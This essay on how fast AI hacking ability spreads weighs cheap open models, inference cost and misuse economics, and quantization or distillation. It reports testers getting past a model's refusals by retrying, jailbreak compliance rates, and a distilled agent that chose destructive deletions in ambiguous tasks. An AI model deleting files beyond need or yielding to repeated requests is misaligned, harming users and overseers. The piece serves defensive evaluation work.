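When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, it restricted access to selected companies and open-source developers, saying it wanted them to start securing the most important systems before similar models became widely available. Within days, the security company AISLE reported that small, cheap models could already do much of what Mythos had done.

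Stanislav Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how AISLE took bugs that Anthropic had publicised, isolated the relevant code and showed it to eight models, most of them open-weight. One bug, in the FreeBSD operating system, was a buffer overflow, where a program writes more data than its allotted space can hold. All eight models found it, including one that uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens. A subtler bug had gone unnoticed in another operating system, OpenBSD, for 27 years. Only one model fully explained it, and another described the code as robust.

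Detecting a bug is weaker evidence of a model's skill if the model also reports the bug in code that doesn't have it. After a reader raised this problem, AISLE showed six of the models a corrected version of the FreeBSD code, three times each. Only one model recognised that the bug was fixed all three times, and three models reported a vulnerability every time.

AISLE sells a system for finding and fixing bugs, so it benefits if people believe that the system around a model matters more than the model. Its tests also gave the models a lot of help. AISLE chose the code, explained where some of the data came from and, for the OpenBSD bug, hinted at the kind of arithmetic error involved. Semgrep, another security company, gave open and frontier models the whole files and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None identified either bug, and most still failed when Semgrep pointed out the right function.

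AISLE then built a simple scanner that searches an entire codebase. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the scanner repeatedly found the FreeBSD bug with models as small as the one with 3.6 billion active parameters, but it doesn't report rediscovering the OpenBSD bug. *Will It Mythos?*, by the independent developer swelljoe (2026), describes a test designed to separate recognizing a bug from finding it. Several models could identify each of nine bugs found by Mythos when told what to look for, and the test measures how many they find without that help.

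Fort is clear that AISLE did not show open models finding and exploiting these bugs from start to finish. Mythos had written a working FreeBSD attack that split its payload across 15 requests. The smaller models suggested other approaches, but nobody tested them. So The Decoder's headline, *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, goes well beyond the evidence.

Even so, the results are a problem for anyone who relies on frontier tests for early warning. Several of the models were released months before Mythos, and they could already recognise a serious bug when shown the right code. Open models have since gone further. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The model started from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, so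 it too had a strong hint about where to look.

### The adaptation buffer

Policy researcher Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) proposed treating the delay between frontier and widely available models as an "adaptation buffer", a period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can still prepare for it.

Toner distinguishes between policies aimed at the frontier and policies aimed at a fixed level of ability. A government can plausibly track the few computing clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. But if it wants to keep terrorists from using AI to make smallpox, it has to control every model above a certain level of ability, and such models keep getting cheaper to train. Toner compares this to the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrinking every year, until the authorities have to watch anyone who owns a large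 plot of land.

Toner would use the time before a dangerous capability becomes widely available to strengthen society's defences. Governments could help power companies improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. They could also gain more time by keeping the most advanced models closed for a while, which delays wide access. Better forecasts would let preparation start sooner, perhaps before any model has the capability.

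The time available to prepare for a dangerous ability is shorter than the delay before open-weight models catch up with closed ones. Suppose an open-weight model will match a new closed model in six months. If evaluators take two months to discover a dangerous ability and another month to warn the people who need to know, only three months remain to prepare. Testing before release would recover most of the lost time.

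If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as the Mythos preview was, defenders had about seven months between Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 and the publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters in November. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance urged organisations to prepare. Tom Uren (2026) argued at the time, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open models had already made the debate about restricting access moot. That was premature, since AISI still found a gap of several months, and a restriction can be worthwhile even if it only gives defenders more time.

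It is harder to judge whether defenders used the time well. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October that strained emergency response teams. Lambert saw the strain as a sign that the system was working, because more people were trying to patch the internet, but it also suggests that a lot remained to be patched.

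Toner acknowledges that the strategy might not work. The buffer might be too short, or critical infrastructure too hard to fix. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes already released open-weight models much better at hacking. There would then be no buffer, because nobody can recall those models.

### Does a late copy need its own test?

Suppose a leading company has shown that its model can carry out a dangerous cyberattack. A year later, a smaller company trains a model of similar general ability for a tenth of the price. There is a reasonable case for letting the smaller company skip the test for this capability. Governments already know that AI can do this, and defenders should already be preparing. Testing is also a heavier burden on a small developer, because a $1 million set of tests adds 1% to the cost of a $100 million training run but 10% to the cost of a $10 million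 one. And if equally capable open-weight models are already available, another one adds little to what attackers can already do.

We can't tell from similar general ability whether the new model can carry out the attack. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking tasks but nearly seven on a long attack. In AISLE's tests, a model could analyse one bug perfectly and completely miss another. The Decoder suggested that Kimi K3's weakness at writing exploits might result from distillation, which would fit US allegations that Moonshot had trained on the outputs of Anthropic's models. A copy made this way might have most of the original's skills but lack the dangerous one. A model could also be better at attacks than we would expect from its general ability if the new developer has trained it heavily on security work.

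The new developer's safeguards may also differ from the original developer's, so knowing that the original model was dangerous does not show that the new developer can control its own. The original may be available only through a service that monitors users and bans those who misuse it. When AISI tested DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

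A company that keeps its model closed could skip the capability test by assuming the model has the dangerous ability, adopting the matching safeguards and testing those. This won't work for an open-weight release, because users can remove the safeguards. The developer needs to know what the model can do to decide whether it is safe to publish without them.

Tests of late copies also help people outside the company. AISI estimates how far open models lag by testing followers as well as leaders, and without such tests defenders wouldn't know when open models had caught up. The tests can be fairly cheap because evaluators are looking for a known ability and can reuse the tasks that revealed it in the first model. They are most valuable for the first few copies, especially the first one whose developer plans to publish the parameters. By the tenth equally capable open-weight model, the money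 would probably do more good if spent on defence.

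## Does cheaper inference increase misuse if the model is no more capable?

Cheaper inference usually does increase misuse, because someone with a fixed budget can make more attempts at a task or let the model work longer on each attempt. More attempts raise the odds of success at anything the model can already do occasionally. Working longer can let the model finish tasks it would never finish on a small budget, so in practice it becomes more capable without any change to its parameters.

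### More attempts for the same money

If each attempt costs c, a budget of B buys n = B/c attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table shows what happens with a budget of $1,000 and a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts (p = 0.1%).

| Cost per attempt | Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Average number of successes |
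|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 100 | 10% | 0.1 |
| $1 | 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| $0.10 | 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10 |

Someone who needs to succeed only once, for example to break into a particular company, gains almost nothing from further price cuts once the chance of at least one success is close to 100%. But price cuts continue to help someone who wants as many victims as possible, because the average number of successes keeps growing as the price falls.

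The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is often untrue of repeated attempts on one target. Suppose one company in ten has a flaw that the model finds in 1% of attempts, and the other nine have no flaw it can find. The average chance per attempt is still 0.1%, but 1,000 attempts on one randomly chosen company would succeed only about 10% of the time. An attacker who tried 1,000 different companies once each would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Cheaper inference therefore helps attackers most when they don't care which company they breach.

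Retries can make up for a weaker model. When UK AISI and CAISI tested the open-weight Kimi K3 on a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two best closed models had succeeded in six and seven of ten. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10% and its attempts are independent, it has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, about the same as one of those closed models has in a single attempt. But one success in ten is weak evidence for a 10% rate, and the simulation did not penalize setting off alarms. On a real network, the first failed attempt might prompt the defenders to fix the vulnerability.

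Retrying doesn't help if p is zero. In the same assessment, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. Kimi K3 might succeed with more attempts, but the results don't show how many it would need.

### When an attack pays

A criminal who wants money needs the average attempt to bring in more than it costs. If a success is worth V, the attack pays when:

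pV > c

Dividing both sides by p gives V > c/p. The right-hand side is the average cost of a success, so cheaper inference makes less valuable targets worth attacking.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured all of these quantities in a project with Anthropic's fellowship programme. They studied smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, because an exploit of one has an obvious dollar value. In October 2025 they had an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 examine 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws, working only in simulation. Examining all of them cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. The agent found two contracts it could exploit, for a total of $3,694.

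p = 2 ÷ 2,849 ≈ 0.07%

pV ≈ 0.07% × $1,847 ≈ $1.30

The average attempt therefore brought in $1.30 and cost $1.22, for a total profit of $218. At a tenth of the inference price, the same two finds would have made about $3,350, or 15 times as much. The break-even value of a find would have dropped from $1,738 to $174. The researchers had excluded more than 20,000 other contracts because each had less than $1,000 available to trade, and some could become worth attacking at the lower price.

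Two successes are too few to estimate p precisely. One of the finds was worth about $2,500, and missing it would have turned the profit into a loss. The figures also leave out the attacker's time. But the researchers used only simple filters to choose targets, and a more selective attacker could spend less.

The same project found that the median number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by 70% over four generations of Claude models, so the same compute could produce 3.4 times as many exploits. The newer models could also exploit more of the contracts, so their capability improved along with their efficiency.

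Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, explain why the same arithmetic matters outside cryptocurrency. Attackers have usually had to choose between a crude attack on millions of people and extensive skilled work on one valuable victim. Software with few users was fairly safe because finding a flaw in it cost more than a criminal could expect to make. Cheap models weaken that protection. For $270, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet examine 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It flagged 54, and the researchers confirmed flaws in 19, three of which were severe. Each confirmed flaw cost about $14, plus the human time spent checking.

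Carlini and colleagues also tested whether models could find blackmail material in half a million emails from the energy company Enron. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly identified an affair between colleagues, but processing the whole collection with it would have cost several thousand dollars. The researchers considered some of their attacks too expensive for wide use in 2025 and expected that to change as models got cheaper. They also noted that criminals can tolerate unreliable models. If 10% of attempted exploits fail because the model reported a flaw that didn't exist, the attacker's income falls by only 10%.

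### More time on each task

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens a model can use on a task. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute raised its limit to 50 million tokens and the security company Irregular raised its limit to 1,000 turns, both well above the usual level. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average.

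The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled, so we can estimate the effect of a price cut. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. In that example, each doubling adds a little over 5 points. After a tenfold price cut, an attacker could buy ten times as many tokens with the same money. That is about 3.3 doublings, which would raise the success rate by about 18 points.

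A larger token budget matters most for long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the length of a hacking task by the time a skilled person would need to complete it. It estimates that leading models can complete tasks of about 2 hours 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens, and tasks of about 14 hours with 50 million. The number of tokens a task requires grows roughly in line with the human time, from thousands for a minute's work to millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. No model completed The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. A model that fails such a task on a small budget may simply have run out of tokens.

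The broadest study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), covers up to 12 models and seven benchmarks. The researchers gave models larger token budgets, let them summarise earlier work to continue past their usual memory limits, and allowed them to submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain on the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity from raising the usual budget.

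| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
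| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software benchmarks show small gains partly because their usual token budgets were already large. AISI reports an improvement of about 25% on both when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 tasks and varied a lot between models.

The hacking results are the most worrying. On 71 short tasks, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million. Nobody yet knows how well these models would do with an unlimited budget.

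HealthBench shows that longer effort doesn't always help. This may partly depend on whether a model can find out that it is wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct, and 8.3 points when they didn't. Hackers often get this feedback automatically, because they can see whether an exploit works.

An attacker with more to spend also has to choose between a few long attempts and many short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long. On Humanity's Last Exam, models solved 42% of questions with the long run and 61% with the ten short ones. On TerminalBench, the short runs raised the score from 66% to 72%, but only when the total budget reached 5 to 10 million tokens. With less than that, they ended too soon to be useful. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that agents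 on four benchmarks kept improving up to 100 million tokens, but that starting a new session eventually became a better use of tokens than continuing the old one. So as prices fall, it makes sense for an attacker to make attempts longer before running more of them.

Because budgets affect scores so much, a test can make a more efficient system look more capable. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compared two systems for running the same OpenAI models as agents on TerminalBench. One scored much higher within the standard time limit, but most of the gap disappeared when the researchers extended the limit up to 32-fold, so its advantage was mostly speed. *CT0* (2026), which describes a model built for security work, warns that a hacking score reported without a budget "measures the budget as much as the model".

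Whether a price cut calls for a new test depends on how the developer ran the old one. If evaluators kept raising the budget until the model stopped improving, the existing results show how well it performs at the budgets attackers can now afford. If they stopped while the success rate was still rising, a large enough price cut gives attackers a budget nobody has tested.

### Trading training compute for inference compute

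A weaker model can also match a stronger one by using more inference tokens. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a fellowship project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compared models by training compute. Models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million inference tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, the PhD-level science exam, while those trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300.

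1,600,000 ÷ 111,300 ≈ 14.4

The smaller models therefore needed about 14 times as many tokens to make up for having a tenth of the training compute. The article gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude (25-fold) when it is about 1.2, but this error doesn't undermine its argument. Earlier work by Villalobos and Atkinson, which the article cites, suggested that cutting training compute tenfold requires 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes the tradeoff in the other direction, stating that ten times as much inference improves performance about as much as 3 to 10 times as much pretraining.

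If the smaller models became 14 times cheaper to run, using them to match the larger models on this exam would cost only as much as 111,300 of the smaller models' tokens did before. The two groups probably differ less in compute than in tokens, because smaller models usually perform fewer operations per token.

Applying the 14-fold figure to hacking or weapons work would be a mistake, because it comes from comparing averages of the top-scoring models in each group, and those models differ in age and design as well as in training compute. Extra tokens also eventually stop helping, and Ruiloba Portilla found that larger models tend to benefit more from extra tokens on harder tasks. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20b, and it improved about five times as much with each additional token on a scientific programming benchmark. A small model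 with a large token budget is therefore least likely to catch up on the long, difficult work that a serious attack requires.

Ord argues that this trade helps some wrongdoers more than others. If good performance requires long runs, stealing or downloading a model's parameters is worth less, because the user still has to pay for inference. That expense is an obstacle for someone who wants to use the model at scale, but a much smaller one for someone who wants a few excellent answers, such as information needed to obtain a chemical or biological weapon. Someone seeking only a few answers would also have more models to choose from.

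### What dangerous work costs now

Simple hacking is already very cheap. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a study for RAND, reused a set of hacking challenges from an earlier experiment. In that experiment, both novices and technical users found the harder challenges very difficult, even with eight hours and chatbots from August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The people running it supplied no meaningful security knowledge.

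This was mainly a gain in capability, but it shows how little price now matters to someone with a single easy target. Cutting the cost per target from $20 to $2 would hardly change that person's plans, but it would save someone with 10,000 targets $180,000, reducing the bill from $200,000 to $20,000.

AISI has a cleaner comparison of price at equal ability. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released about five months later, cost $0.28, 45 times less. These figures use advertised prices, and tasks that both models always solve are probably among the easier ones. A 100-million-token run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, but V4-Pro did not get as far as even Sonnet 4.5, an older and weaker Anthropic model.

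Original research is at the expensive end. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a new attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage fees, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in that branch of cryptography. The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength, but HAWK was only a candidate standard and no production system depended on it. If the cost of such work fell 13-fold in a year, which is Epoch AI's average for general benchmarks, repeating it would cost less than $8,000, an amount far more people can afford.

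Attackers would still have to check the model's results, however. Mythos Preview also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, for about the same fee. Two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the result was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because they could run it from start to finish. An attacker who cannot run a quick test may end up with many cheap, plausible ideas and no affordable way to tell which of them work.

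### Costs that do not fall with the price of compute

Cheaper inference has less effect when compute is a small part of an attacker's costs. If an attempt costs $10 and $9 of that is compute, a tenfold cut in the price of compute lowers the total to $1.90, and the same budget buys more than five times as many attempts. If only $1 is compute, the total falls to $9.10, and the budget buys about 10% more attempts. Non-compute costs might include stolen passwords, servers or moving money without getting caught. For a physical weapon, they include materials, equipment and laboratory skills.

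Monitoring can limit misuse even when attempts are cheap. If a provider has a 0.5% chance of detecting each malicious attempt and permanently bans users it catches, an attacker with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has only about a 17% chance of succeeding before being banned. Cheaper attempts don't raise that figure, although opening new accounts can. Open-weight models such as V4-Pro have no such limit, so the steepest price cuts may do the most harm when they come from these models.

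Defenders benefit from the same price cuts. By Xiao and colleagues' figures, a developer could scan its own contract for $1.22 and prevent an average loss of about $1.30, the same margin an attacker would get. The developer can also run the scan before releasing the code, and fixing a flaw once stops every attacker who might have used it.

Some evidence suggests that defenders gain less than attackers from the same spending. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that the best agent setups exploited 43.7% of smart-contract cases but repaired only 23.4%, although the repair test used a narrower set of contracts. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), agents solved more hacking challenges when they had larger budgets, but extra spending did not meaningfully improve their results in a defensive investigation exercise. Sperisen and colleagues add that purely offensive tests can't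 show which side gains more overall, because they don't measure how much AI helps defenders.

Finding a flaw also does little good if nobody fixes it. Xiao and colleagues couldn't find a way to contact the developer of one of the two vulnerable contracts. Four days after the agent discovered the flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. When Carlini and colleagues reported the flaws in browser extensions, only one developer replied. Falling prices probably favour attackers most when software is abandoned or poorly maintained.

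### Where volume matters most

The number of attempts matters most for fraud. Fraudsters can approach a new person each time, so their attempts are closer to independent, and they can profit from a tiny success rate. A scam that costs 1 cent per message and earns $500 from one recipient in 100,000 brings in half a cent per message, so it loses money. If the cost drops to a tenth of a cent, the scam brings in five times what it costs. The model is already a negligible expense for generic messages, so price cuts should matter more for scams that involve researching each victim or keeping up a conversation for weeks. Income would not keep growing in step with the number of messages, because people may become warier as these scams multiply and banks can block payments.

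Cheaper inference can help an attacker search thousands of neglected programs for easy flaws or work longer on a single well-protected network. Of the three fields, cyberattacks have the strongest evidence that longer effort raises a model's ability. They also give the best reason to rerun tests on an unchanged model after a large price cut, if the model was still improving when the earlier tests stopped.

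The volume of model output matters least in biology, because each physical attempt takes time, money and skill that a cheaper model doesn't provide. A thousand candidate designs are of little use to someone who can make and test only two. Running the model for longer could still matter if it produces better advice. HealthBench offers weak reassurance about this because it tests medical conversations rather than weapons work. It would be more useful to run a biology evaluation with a much larger inference budget and see whether the answers improve.

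## Is a compressed or distilled model as safe as the original?

Quantizing a model to 8 bits per parameter rarely has much effect on how often it refuses harmful requests. At 4 bits, the effect ranges from none to the loss of most refusals, and is worst in small models. A distilled model can pick up bad behavior as well as skills from the larger model it learns from.

### How each method changes the model

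Quantization to 4 bits rounds each parameter to one of sixteen values, which saves memory and lets suitable chips run the model faster. *ReSET* (2026) reports that Nvidia's B200 chip processes NVFP4, the company's 4-bit format, about four times as fast as 16-bit numbers. Pruning removes parameters that seem to contribute little. A distilled model (the student) has its own parameters and may come from a different model family than the larger model (the teacher).

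Developers usually check that a compressed or distilled model is still useful, but that doesn't show whether it still refuses the same requests as the original. A parameter that has no effect on a maths answer might affect how the model responds when someone asks for help with a weapon.

Moving a model to a cheaper chip is, by itself, a poor reason to repeat safeguard tests, because the model's parameters stay the same. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) ran two unchanged 16-bit models twice on 100 prompts and got identical text every time. When Kaya rounded three models to 8 bits, only 7% to 35% of their replies matched the originals word for word. A new chip or software package may do the arithmetic slightly differently and so change the wording of some replies, but there is little reason to expect it to make a model more or less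 likely to refuse. Kaya found no significant difference in compliance when running the same 16-bit models in two software packages.

### Refusals after quantization

An early comparison, *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong and colleagues, 2024), was fairly reassuring about quantization. According to the summary in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026), the study found that quantization was generally safer than pruning and that Llama 2 models kept or improved their fairness at 4 bits or more. *Silent Alarm* (2026) also cites the study as evidence that moderate 4-bit quantization can preserve or improve trustworthiness. The newer experiments described here cover only quantization, but pruned models deserve at least as much testing because pruning did worse in the 2024 comparison.

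Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, asked five linguists to rate answers to 1,067 risky questions. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 7.4% of them at full precision and 7.8% after 4-bit quantization using a method called QUIK, a difference of about four questions. At 2 bits, using another method, QUIP#, unsafe answers rose to 13.5%, and gibberish or repetitive answers rose from 0.7% to 6.3%. The best method also depended on the model. According to an AI judge, QUIK left Llama's share of safe answers at about 93% but cut Mistral 7B's from 85% to 76%.

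Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, looked for compressed models that would pass a quality check but had lost many of their refusals. Of 51 combinations of model and format, nine scored no more than two points below the original on quality, while their refusal rate on harmful requests fell by at least 10 percentage points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods, and the other two used 2 or 3 bits. In the worst case, the refusal rate of a GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B fell by 68 percentage points even though its quality score rose. AI judges labelled the responses, and the largest models had about 7 billion parameters, so these results provide little evidence about frontier models.

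Kaya's experiment suggests that studies disagree so much because the effect of compression depends on the model and the test. Kaya registered the main tests in advance and compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their 4-bit versions. In one test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and let the model continue. The original Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content for 18.0% of requests, and the 4-bit version did so for 24.2%. On a different test, the 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around refusals) than the original, 34.8% compared with 45.0%. But it also refused more harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, so it had not simply become better at recognising harm. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

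Kaya then checked whether any disturbance of the same size would have done the same, using models of this form:

new parameters = original parameters + a × rounding error

Setting a to 1 gives the 4-bit model, and setting it to 0 gives the original. Across values from −1 to 2, each increase of 1 raised Qwen's harmful continuations by about 4.6 points and lowered Llama's compliance by 7.2 points. When Kaya shuffled the rounding errors or replaced them with random noise of the same size, the effects went in both directions and averaged close to zero. The changes in refusals therefore depended on the particular pattern of rounding errors, which varies with the model and the quantization method.

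That makes it risky to apply one study's result to another compressed copy, even of the same model. Kadadekar's GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 3B refused direct requests for harmful help 21 percentage points less often than the original, while Kaya's GPTQ version of the same model complied with jailbreak prompts 5 points less often. The studies used different prompts and different compressed copies, so we can't tell which accounts for the disagreement. Both found that Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format for running models on personal computers, had little effect on average refusal rates, although Kadadekar rejected one of six models in that format after other checks.

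The best evidence on a large model is reassuring. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests at 16 bits, 89.7% at 8 bits and 88.5% in the 4-bit NVFP4 format. These figures are averages across types of harm, so a rise in one category could hide a drop in another. They also come from the model's developer and cover only one model, so they don't show that large models are safe to compress in general.

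Compression may reduce safety more in small reasoning models. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that compressing a model to 4 bits lowered its safety score from 40% to 10% when it had only 512 tokens for reasoning. Compressing to 8 bits lowered the score by 3 to 7 points. With 2,048 tokens, the 4-bit model scored within 1.4 points of the original model with 1,024. Extra reasoning can therefore restore much of the lost safety, but it uses some of the compute that compression saves.

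| Source | Model | Compression | What they measured | Original | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kharinaev and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 4-bit (QUIK) | Unsafe answers | 7.4% | 7.8% |
| Kharinaev and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 2-bit (QUIP#) | Unsafe answers | 7.4% | 13.5% |
| Kaya | Qwen2.5-3B | 4-bit | Harmful content after a compliant start | 18.0% | 24.2% |
| Kaya | Llama-3.2-3B | 4-bit | Compliance with jailbreaks | 45.0% | 34.8% |
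| Reflection | Beam (501B) | 4-bit (NVFP4) | Harmful requests refused or redirected | 88.9% | 88.5% |

Al Hakim and colleagues tested five quantization methods on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that safety declined more in Korean and Arabic than in English. A developer who tests refusals only in English could miss these larger declines.

### Is there any need to repeat capability tests?

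Quantization has little effect on the benchmark scores of large models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that quantizing to NVFP4 lowered the average score of a 375-billion-parameter model by 0.6 points and that of a 32-billion-parameter model by 1.1. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) reports similarly small changes in models of 253 and 671 billion parameters. The 253-billion-parameter model went from 75.7% to 74.8% on GPQA Diamond, a science exam.

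If the original model was thoroughly tested for dangerous capabilities, these results give little reason to repeat the tests on a quantized copy. Rounding errors can also build up over a long chain of reasoning, which is more likely to weaken the copy's performance on a difficult attack than improve it. The exception, as with any large price cut, is a model that was still improving when the original tests reached their token limit.

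Kadadekar's results show that a model can lose its refusals of harmful requests while keeping its quality score, so an unchanged benchmark score can't replace a safeguard evaluation. Compressing a model doesn't change any separate filters the developer uses to block harmful requests, but someone who runs an open-weight model at home may not have those filters.

### What a student learns from its teacher

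A student model can learn skills without learning when to refuse. If it trains only on a teacher's maths and coding answers, its training data contains no examples of the teacher refusing a request. The theoretical paper *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures* (2026) argues that skills transfer more easily than safety when the teacher's safety depends mainly on external controls. For instance, training on the teacher's answers doesn't copy a filter that screens the teacher's users.

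A distilled model can be safer on one measure and less safe on another. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary instruction-tuned models. Toxic output on harmless prompts was slightly more common in the distilled models (20% against 18%), and stereotyping was about twice as common (10.5% against 4.9%). But in one privacy test, the distilled models leaked information 5% of the time, compared with 22% for the instruction-tuned models.

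A student model can pick up some of its teacher's traits from data that seem unrelated to them, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) called "subliminal learning". Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a teacher to love cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and train a student on the rest. The student then names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when teacher and student shared the same base model. It was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and they also found it for a few animals in the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B.

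Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile in open-weight models. It appeared when they used LoRA, a training method that saves compute by leaving the original parameters fixed and learning a small set of adjustments to them. The effect was weak or absent with too few or too many adjustments, and it disappeared when they trained all the parameters. The system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) also had to be the same in training and testing. In one case, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the matching prompt and 13% with no prompt, compared with 9% before training. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so we don't know whether the same limits apply to its models.

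An unsafe habit can spread in a similar way to a harmless preference for an animal. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) describes a teacher trained to delete files and accounts when milder options were available. The teacher then wrote plans for tasks that didn't call for deletion, and the researchers removed every plan that mentioned it. A student trained on the remaining plans still chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

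Part of that increase came from distillation itself, which taught students to act at once instead of investigating. The control group, whose teacher was trained in the same format on reversible actions, chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of tasks. When the researchers let students investigate and carry out their actions, 33.9% of the first group's attempts permanently destroyed something, compared with 11.2% for the control group and 6.4% for the original model. Results on the first test ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% between training runs. All the training used LoRA, and full training might weaken the effect, as it did for Nief and colleagues.

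A teacher model's traits can also transfer to students from other model families. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made one version of Qwen3-32B more willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and another less willing. They trained students from other families on one version's answers or the other's, using only ordinary science and reasoning questions that both versions could answer correctly. They then tested the students on workplace decisions that pitted an objective against a risk to people. Granite-4.1-8B avoided harm in 52% of cases after learning from the cautious teacher and 28% after learning from the other. The effect was weaker and less consistent with teachers based on a Mistral model.

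Researchers deliberately altered the teachers in these experiments, so the results don't show how often ordinary distillation passes on a serious flaw. Tang and Yen's cautious teacher also made its students more cautious, so a safe teacher could be an advantage. The risk is greater when a company trains on outputs from a model whose behaviour it hasn't tested.

The results are a good reason to run alignment evaluations on distilled models, especially tests in which an agent can choose between safe and harmful actions. Standard refusal tests could easily miss the problem. Tang and Yen found no consistent difference on two of them between students of the cautious and harm-accepting teachers. General capability tests would not have revealed the problem in Dang and colleagues' student either, since it scored 65.7% on a broad knowledge exam, close to the original model's 68.4%. A student that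 distillation has made stronger than the model it started from still needs its own capability tests, unless its developer treats it as having all the teacher's dangerous abilities.

### Would a short regression test be enough?

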